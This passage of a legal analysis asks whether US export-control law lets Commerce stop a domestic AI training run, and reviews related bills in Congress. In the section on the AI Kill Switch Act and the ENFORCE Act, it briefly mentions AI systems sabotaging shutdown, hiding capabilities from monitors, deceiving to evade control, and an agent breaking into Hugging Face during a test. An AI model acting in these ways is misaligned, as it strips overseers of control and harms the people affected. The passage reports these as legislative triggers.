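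The government's most useful precedent is the other D.C. Circuit case, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had blacklisted Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, over forced labor. The company argued that the blacklisting provision covered threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not human rights abuses. Judge Katsas rejected this argument, relying on ECRA's catch-all clause for other actions needed to carry out the act. The act's policy statement names human rights, so protecting them helps carry out the act.

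Because the policy statement also includes preventing terrorism and weapons proliferation, the government could similarly argue that the catch-all clause covers dangerous AI training even if the six entries don't. Katsas gave little weight to the idea that Congress excludes whatever it leaves off a list, which is the company's argument about the six subjects. He also refused to draw any conclusion from a pending bill that would have added human rights to the provision, so the company would gain little from citing bills that would add AI to ECRA.

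These advantages give the government a stronger case under the catch-all clause than the wording alone suggests. But when Commerce blacklisted Changji Esquel, it restricted exports to a foreign company, so only its reason for the control was new. An order against domestic training would be a new kind of control. The clause probably doesn't authorize one, but to win an ultra vires suit, the company would have to show more than that the government's reading is probably wrong.

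Katsas also doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations can be the basis for an ultra vires claim. If he is right, the company could not rely on the definition of "support" in section 744.6 or on anything else that appears only in the EAR.

### Independent judgment after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

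Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, worries about what the decision means for BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security" when it blacklists foreign companies. BIS would have trouble defending its letter to the Texas company under the new approach, because it would be stating for the first time, and in a private letter, that section 744.6 covers domestic training.

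But *Loper Bright* may not apply. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting AI development, describes the decision as an interpretation of the APA, and ECRA exempts Commerce from the section that the Court interpreted. The company could answer that the Court also relied on a much older principle that judges say what the law is. A judge could then decide independently what ECRA means before asking how plainly Commerce had violated it. That would help the company a little, but it would still have to show a clear violation, because the Supreme Court required one in the nuclear storage case, a year after *Loper Bright*. The judge's independent reading would matter much more in a criminal trial.

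The government could also borrow a textual argument from the FedEx case. ECRA kept the EAR in force as they stood on August 13, 2018, and Millett treated this as a sign that Congress had accepted Commerce's strict-liability rule. By 2018, section 744.6 covered biological weapons in "any country or destination worldwide," and BIS could already send notices about activities that "could involve" support. BIS could argue that Congress endorsed both phrases, which would answer the complaint that "could involve" goes further than the statute.

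This argument is decent on the words but weak on domestic research. Commerce had openly enforced strict liability for decades, so Congress had a known practice to accept. But Commerce wasn't known to use section 744.6 against work inside the United States. And the phrase "may assist or benefit" dates from 2021, so Congress can't have endorsed it in 2018.

### Major questions and the tariff decision

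Under the major questions doctrine, a court requires clear authorization from Congress before it accepts an executive branch claim to a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to move the country's electricity away from coal. A year later, it refused to let the Biden administration cancel $430 billion in student loans.

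Mark and Scher have no doubt that an approval system for AI models would raise a major question, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. An article in War on the Rocks is more cautious, arguing that *if* courts extend the major questions doctrine to AI, clear authorization from Congress will be the only durable basis for federal control of frontier models.

The government would argue that pausing one training run because of one danger does not raise a major question. The company should answer that the scope of the power BIS claims matters more than how narrowly BIS first used it. If training a general model "could involve" support for a weapon, BIS could send the same letter to every frontier developer in the country. The company has the stronger argument, because BIS's theory has no obvious limit.

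The U.S. Supreme Court most recently considered a broad reading of an old statute in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. Six justices held that those words do not authorize tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to reach that result.

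All six justices treated the fact that no president had ever found a tariff power in the 1977 act as strong evidence that the act didn't contain one, and that reasoning would help the company a good deal. The controls on US persons' weapons work date from 1991, and there is no public record of BIS using them to stop research with no foreign involvement. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called even the June order to Anthropic, which did concern foreigners, an unprecedented use of export control law.

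In other ways the tariff case was easier for the challengers. Tariffs are taxes, and Roberts relied heavily on the fact that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. ECRA plainly allows Commerce to require licenses for activities, so the company can dispute only which activities. The tariff challengers who won also had a specialized court with jurisdiction over their claims, the Court of International Trade, and the justices decided what the statute authorized without applying the Hail Mary test. An AI developer has no equivalent court.

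The government asked for an exception to the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett rejected it for tariffs, but accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents more flexibility in other national security matters. Justice Kavanaugh argued for the exception in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined. The other three justices didn't need to decide the question, so it is still open for a statute like ECRA.

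BIS would find the exception awkward to use. It would have to argue that the case is about foreign affairs, but to bring the training run under ECRA, it may also have to argue that the weapons entries need no foreign element. BIS could truthfully say that a biological weapon threatens national security wherever somebody makes it, but an exception based on that argument would also cover a good deal of ordinary crime.

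### Deference on national security

Courts usually defer to the executive branch on national security and foreign policy. In both ECRA cases, the D.C. Circuit deferred to Commerce's reading of the statute as well as to its judgment about danger.

The company would almost certainly lose a dispute over whether the model is dangerous. Few judges would second-guess an official who testifies, perhaps with classified evidence, that a model could help someone make a virus more lethal, particularly if the company's own tests suggest the same. The company should therefore concede that the danger may be real and argue that ECRA doesn't cover it.

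Judges have less reason to defer on what the statute means. They defer because presidents are responsible for foreign policy and know things judges don't. Neither is a reason to think BIS knows better than a judge whether Congress meant to cover research in Texas. In the tariff case, the Court did not defer to the President's reading of the emergency powers act, although he had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits.

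Millett also described ECRA as regulating the movement of dangerous items across US borders, and the company would certainly quote this. The remark doesn't settle the question, because she made it in passing in a case about packages and had quoted the activity power earlier in the same opinion. But it suggests how a judge with no stake in the debate naturally thinks of the act.

The government would answer, correctly, that this kind of deference comes from older Supreme Court cases about passports and travel to Cuba, and that *Loper Bright* did not overrule those cases. A trial judge worried about biological weapons may readily rely on that argument.

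### Due process and secret letters

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. An "is informed" letter tells the company what it may not do but gives it no chance to respond first. According to Just Security, the government does not make these letters public, so the company probably could not find out how BIS had treated other developers.

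Mark and Scher consider the due process problems of an AI approval system negligible, though they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. But they are discussing a public system with known procedures. A secret letter that stops a half-finished training run is more troubling, because the company has already paid for weeks of computing and the unfinished model loses value as competitors advance.

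The Texas company's best precedent may be a 2014 D.C. Circuit case. The President had ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up several wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The Texas company could reasonably ask for the same.

The government would reply that it can act first in an emergency and hear objections afterward, and that the company can apply for a license. A judge would probably accept this for a few weeks, but it would become less convincing if BIS left the application unanswered for months.

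If the company won on this point, the judge would order BIS to disclose its unclassified reasons and consider the company's response, but BIS could then send the same letter again. Broader due process arguments look weaker. The company could hardly argue that the rule was too vague after a letter had told it exactly what to stop. FedEx had also argued that strict liability itself violated due process, but the trial judge found the policy rational and FedEx did not appeal on that point.

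### Does an order against training restrain speech?

In the 1990s, the government required a license to export encryption software, and it counted posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that this requirement unconstitutionally restrained speech. A federal court in California agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. Commerce was running the licensing under the EAR by the time an appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999. That court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued another on the question, so the opinion doesn't bind any court.

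Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, won a more lasting decision in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Since then, according to Mark and Scher, courts have frequently upheld restrictions on software, in one case upholding an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software.

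Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI by distinguishing a model's algorithms from its weights. Engineers write training algorithms in readable code and discuss them with each other, so the First Amendment probably protects them. The weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture can be expressive even though its elevator shafts are not.

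On this view, an order against training restrains very little speech. The engineers could still write their training code, publish it and lecture about it, but they could not run it on this model. Bernstein and Junger wanted to show their code to other people, whereas the company wants to use its code in private to make something. Similarly, a chemist's right to publish a paper about a reaction doesn't give him a right to carry it out.

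The company could answer that a language model is a tool for producing speech, and that restricting such tools can violate the First Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech. If so, a government that could forbid making models could prevent a great deal of speech without censoring any of it directly. This argument has some force against a general ban on training, but much less against a letter about one model that nobody outside the company will use, when the company can keep using all its other models.

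BIS's position would be harder to defend because it would be stopping the training over what the model could tell people about biology. A restriction based on the content of speech normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means that it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think rules against help with biological weapons could pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. However, the government had named the groups in that case, while BIS's letter would not name anyone.

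If a judge did treat training as speech, the letter would be hard to defend. A licensing system for speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. "Could involve" is not a clear standard, and ECRA removes the usual form of judicial review. That exemption from review protects the letter from most of the company's claims, but it would count against the letter here. Mark and Scher are optimistic about AI licensing partly because they assume Congress would build these safeguards into a new system.

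The First Amendment claim has perhaps a 10 percent chance of succeeding in court, but the company should include it because a constitutional claim does not have to pass the ultra vires test.

### The likely result

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has authority to restrict the development of frontier models in general, and that Congress would have to grant it. They looked most closely at the Defense Production Act, so their view is only indirect evidence about ECRA's activity power. They were also considering a system for the whole industry, but their conclusion is probably right for a single domestic training run too. If a judge had to choose the best reading of ECRA, as in a criminal trial, the government would have perhaps a one-in-eight chance of winning.

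Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) goes further and predicts that courts would immediately stop a mandatory licensing process that had no plausible basis in a statute. That seems too confident here, because a letter that cites section 744.6 and the words "biological weapons" would have at least an arguable basis, and that may be all the government needs under the ultra vires test.

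The letter would probably be unlawful, but the company's chance of winning an ultra vires suit is perhaps 45 percent. The test is hard to meet, and ECRA contains no clear prohibition. But the order would be so far from anything BIS has done before that some judges would find a way to stop it. The D.C. Circuit's decisions also don't bind judges in Texas, where the company might sue, although the Supreme Court's decision on nuclear storage does.

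### Why an unlawful order could last for months

The company would first ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends an order while a case continues. It would have to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer harm no later judgment can repair, and that an injunction is fair to both sides and good for the public. Months of lost training might well count as irreparable harm. But many judges would leave the order in place, because suspending it could contribute to a catastrophe if they were wrong about the danger, and keeping it would delay one company and lose it money.

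Appeals are slow compared with AI development, and a frontier model left half-trained for a year is probably not worth finishing. Commerce blacklisted Changji Esquel in July 2020. The trial judge refused an injunction in November 2021, and the company was still on the list when the appeals court upheld that refusal in July 2022. Even the tariff challengers, who won, got their Supreme Court decision about a year after the first tariffs, and the government collected the tariffs in the meantime.

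The developer might also be the only party in a position to sue. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers noticed at once, and one of them went to court within two weeks. If BIS stopped a training run by private letter, no customer would lose anything it already had, and the public might never hear about it. The developer may need BIS's goodwill for its next export license and might decide not to sue, as Anthropic decided in June.

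Commerce could also end a lawsuit that was going badly for it by withdrawing the letter, much as lifting the June order ended Legion LegalTech's suit. A developer whose training run had been paused for three months would have a strong reason to accept an offer to withdraw the letter, even if Commerce attached conditions it had no power to impose.

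## What Congress has proposed to add

Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by adding AI to ECRA's list of subjects. On May 8, 2024, four House members introduced a bill that would do something close to that, the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, or ENFORCE Act.

### The ENFORCE Act

As introduced, the bill would have let the President control US persons' activities anywhere in the world that related to "specific covered artificial intelligence systems." A second provision would have let him require a Commerce Department license for activities that may support the "design, development, production" or use of such a system.

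Training a model clearly counts as developing an AI system. The company in the domestic training case could no longer object that nobody is making a weapon, because ECRA would control the model itself. The company would also gain little from the word "specific", since BIS could name the model in a letter.

The bill would have given Commerce a year to define a "covered system." Until then, the term would have meant a system that performs well, or can reasonably be expected to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security. The bill's examples were making weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or use, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Section 744.6 does not cover the last two. Adding safeguards to a system would not have exempted it.

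Neither operative provision contains the word "foreign". The foreign element is in the bill's name, its stated purpose of stopping foreign adversaries from exploiting American AI, and its reference to ECRA's existing policy statement. The bill's sponsors were also thinking about exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill* presents the bill as authority to use export controls on AI, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation*, described its main target as the threat from the Chinese military.

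A developer could have used all this to argue for an unwritten foreign limit, as it can with the weapons entries today, but the argument would have been weaker. Because ECRA uses "shall", reading "missiles" to include American ones would absurdly force BIS to require licenses for work for the US Army. The ENFORCE Act used "may", so a broad reading would not have forced BIS to require licenses from anyone. There is perhaps a three-in-four chance that the bill, as introduced, would have covered the domestic training case.

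The bill would also have changed the emergency powers act's exemption for informational materials by replacing a reference to the 1979 export statute with one to ECRA. In opposing the Anthropic order, Legion LegalTech later argued that a model and its answers are informational materials. The change would probably have weakened that argument.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024, and Open States, a website that tracks legislation, lists no action after that. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2026, congressional leaders were attaching three export bills to the annual defense bill. As Faisal (2026) describes them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, these bills concern chips and chipmaking machines, and none would revive the power over American AI developers.

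### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Section 4812(a) now has one paragraph on items and one on activities. The bill would add a third, covering remote access to items "by a foreign person."

Remote access would mean using an item over a network from a different location. Before controlling such use, Commerce would have to determine that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because software is an item, the power would probably extend to foreigners who send questions to a model, which was the disputed point in June 2026.

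The bill would not cover the domestic training case, because no foreign person has access. But it would cover a company if the facts changed slightly, because the definition requires the user to be foreign and away from the machine, but not abroad. The Canadian engineer in San Francisco meets both conditions when she logs in to a data center in Texas, which is how engineers normally run training jobs. If Commerce made the necessary finding about the chips, it could require her employer to get a license for her to keep working on the run. The bill's supporters have talked about Chinese companies renting American chips, and may not have noticed that the definition also includes foreign engineers working in the United States. The bill could still give BIS more influence over real training runs than anything now in section 744.6.

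The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. That month, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the Senate version, S. 3519. Also in June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, offered it as an amendment to a larger bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

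Part of the idea may become law sooner through the defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including the chip measures in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. According to Faisal, it also addresses Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Leaders expected to release the final text within days. A power limited to Chinese firms and overseas data centers would not affect a Texas company training a model for itself.

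### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, 2026. It would amend the Homeland Security Act rather than ECRA. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and could order them to do so in an emergency. DHS would not have to show a connection to a foreign country or a weapon.

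Under a draft dated July 13, the emergency power can be used only after a "covered incident." These incidents include unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

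The system must have been developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer it to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A literal reading of the revenue test would exclude every new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025, and to cover it DHS would have to treat it as the same technology as its predecessors.

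The company in the domestic training case has no customers and no revenue, so the bill would not cover it. DHS would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and might widen them. Even then, it could not act until something had gone wrong, so a developer whose training was proceeding normally could continue, however dangerous the finished model might be. If a half-trained model hid an ability from its developer's monitors, DHS could order a "proportionate" response, which might include stopping the run because the draft's list of responses is open-ended.

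The bill might not cover the breach that drew attention to it. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The date on the draft suggests that the sponsors had written most of the bill before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

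In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As Broadband Breakfast describes them, neither Lieu's draft nor the FRONTIER Act would require a license to train a model.

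### Do the unpassed bills show that the power is missing?

Opponents of the broad reading can infer from these bills that members of Congress who work on export controls thought BIS needed new authority over AI. McCaul, the ENFORCE Act's lead sponsor, said BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control the export of AI systems, as WTTL reported in *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. If BIS couldn't control exports of AI systems, it could hardly control their training inside the United States. And when Congress wanted to widen the activity power in 2022, it amended the list.

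This is reasonable evidence of what informed people believed, but courts often give unpassed bills little weight. A bill can fail because the session ran out of time, because members disliked a different part of it, or because some members thought the agency already had the power. McCaul's word was "clear," and sponsors often want to settle a doubt before someone sues. The views of a House committee in 2024 are also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. In *Solid Waste Agency v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2001), the Supreme Court called failed proposals "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. In *Changji Esquel*, a case about ECRA itself, the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of a pending bill.

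BIS's later conduct weakens the inference further. Eight months after McCaul said the agency lacked clear authority over exports of AI systems, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of model weights. It announced its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, while the House bill was still pending in the Senate. BIS plainly did not think it had to wait for Congress, though it may have been wrong about its powers both times.

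The inference is stronger under the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled against the agency partly because Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs. But Congress has not rejected a license requirement for AI training, since the full House never voted on the ENFORCE Act. The unpassed bills should help the developer's case only slightly, and the text and history of ECRA offer better arguments.

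An enacted bill would be better evidence than a proposed one. If Congress enacts the Remote Access Security Act, developers will argue that Congress knew how to extend ECRA to AI and chose to limit the extension to foreign persons. The government could reply that Congress again wrote "foreign" where it wanted that limit and again left the word out of the weapons entries.

### The smallest amendment that would work

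To cover the domestic training case plainly, Congress could add a seventh subject to the six in section 4812(a)(2):

*covered artificial intelligence models, including their training in the United States, whether or not any foreign person receives them or has access to them*

The first four words would probably be enough, but they would lead to the same dispute as "missiles." The remaining words make clear that no foreign element is implied. Congress would also need to add a matching line to section 4813 to authorize the license, like the one in the ENFORCE Act, and four other provisions to make the power usable.

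The Kill Switch draft defines covered training by the cost of the computing power, a test that a developer can apply before it starts. But this test would miss a small biology model, and as computing gets cheaper, it would also miss models as capable as the ones it covers now. The ENFORCE Act instead looks at what the model can do or can be expected to do. This is closer to the actual danger, but it is harsh on an engineer who could go to prison for predicting wrongly. Congress could use computing power to decide who must apply and capabilities to decide who gets a license, with a separate and lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The definition should include models that a company has planned but not begun, so that the word "specific" does not exclude them, and it should state how much fine-tuning counts as training.

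If Congress added AI models to the weapons list in section 4813, the material-contribution test would require BIS to refuse every license application, because training always makes a material contribution to the model being trained. A better rule would require BIS to grant the license unless it finds, in writing, a substantial risk of a listed harm that the developer's safeguards and security do not adequately reduce. The rule would also need a deadline, perhaps 30 days. The ENFORCE Act had neither a standard for decisions nor a deadline. Because section 4812 uses "shall," Congress would also have to decide whether BIS may exempt whole classes of models.

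Commerce may use its authority only to further all of the objectives in ECRA's policy statement, which are mostly about keeping things from foreigners. To address this problem, the Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the statement. The ENFORCE Act would have left the statement unchanged. To cover domestic training, Congress should add the objective of preventing catastrophic harm from AI models developed in the United States, and provide that furthering this objective alone is enough for Commerce to act.

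Unless Congress provides otherwise, ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review would also apply to the new license. The Kill Switch draft offers a model for review in which a company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, DHS has five days to answer, and the company can then go to the D.C. Circuit. Because the order stays in force meanwhile, Congress should also give the court a deadline in cases involving a half-finished training run.

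With these additions, the smallest amendment would be several pages long. Congress could pass the seventh entry alone, and it would probably be valid, but BIS would then have to devise the rest by regulation, and courts could do little to review those regulations.

### Whether an export statute is the right place

The best reason to use ECRA is speed. BIS already has the staff and the power to impose penalties, and it has set technical thresholds for chips before. Some of the danger is also foreign, because spies can steal an American model's weights without an export license. Congress can attach an ECRA amendment to the annual defense bill, as it did with the two-word change in 2022, while it might take years to agree on a new regulator.

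Most of the drawbacks come from the same features. Congress let BIS act by private letter, without public comment and almost without judicial review, because it expected the agency to deal with foreign threats. Those shortcuts are much harder to justify when an American company wants to do research in its own building. They would also make the license more vulnerable if a court decided that the First Amendment protects training. BIS knows a lot about chips and smugglers, but it would have to rely on others for most of the expertise needed to judge whether a model is safe. The committees that oversee ECRA, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, would be an odd choice to oversee a domestic safety program.

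BIS would also have power over both the training and the exports of the same companies. A developer that disputed a training license would know that the same agency decides whether it may serve customers abroad. Commerce has already obtained promises about future model releases as part of lifting an export restriction, and power over training would give it much more to bargain with.

These objections seem to outweigh the convenience of using BIS for a permanent system. A separate statute could give the decision to professional model testers and let courts review it normally. If Congress wants something within months, an ECRA amendment that expires after two or three years would be defensible, provided it includes the standard and the review.
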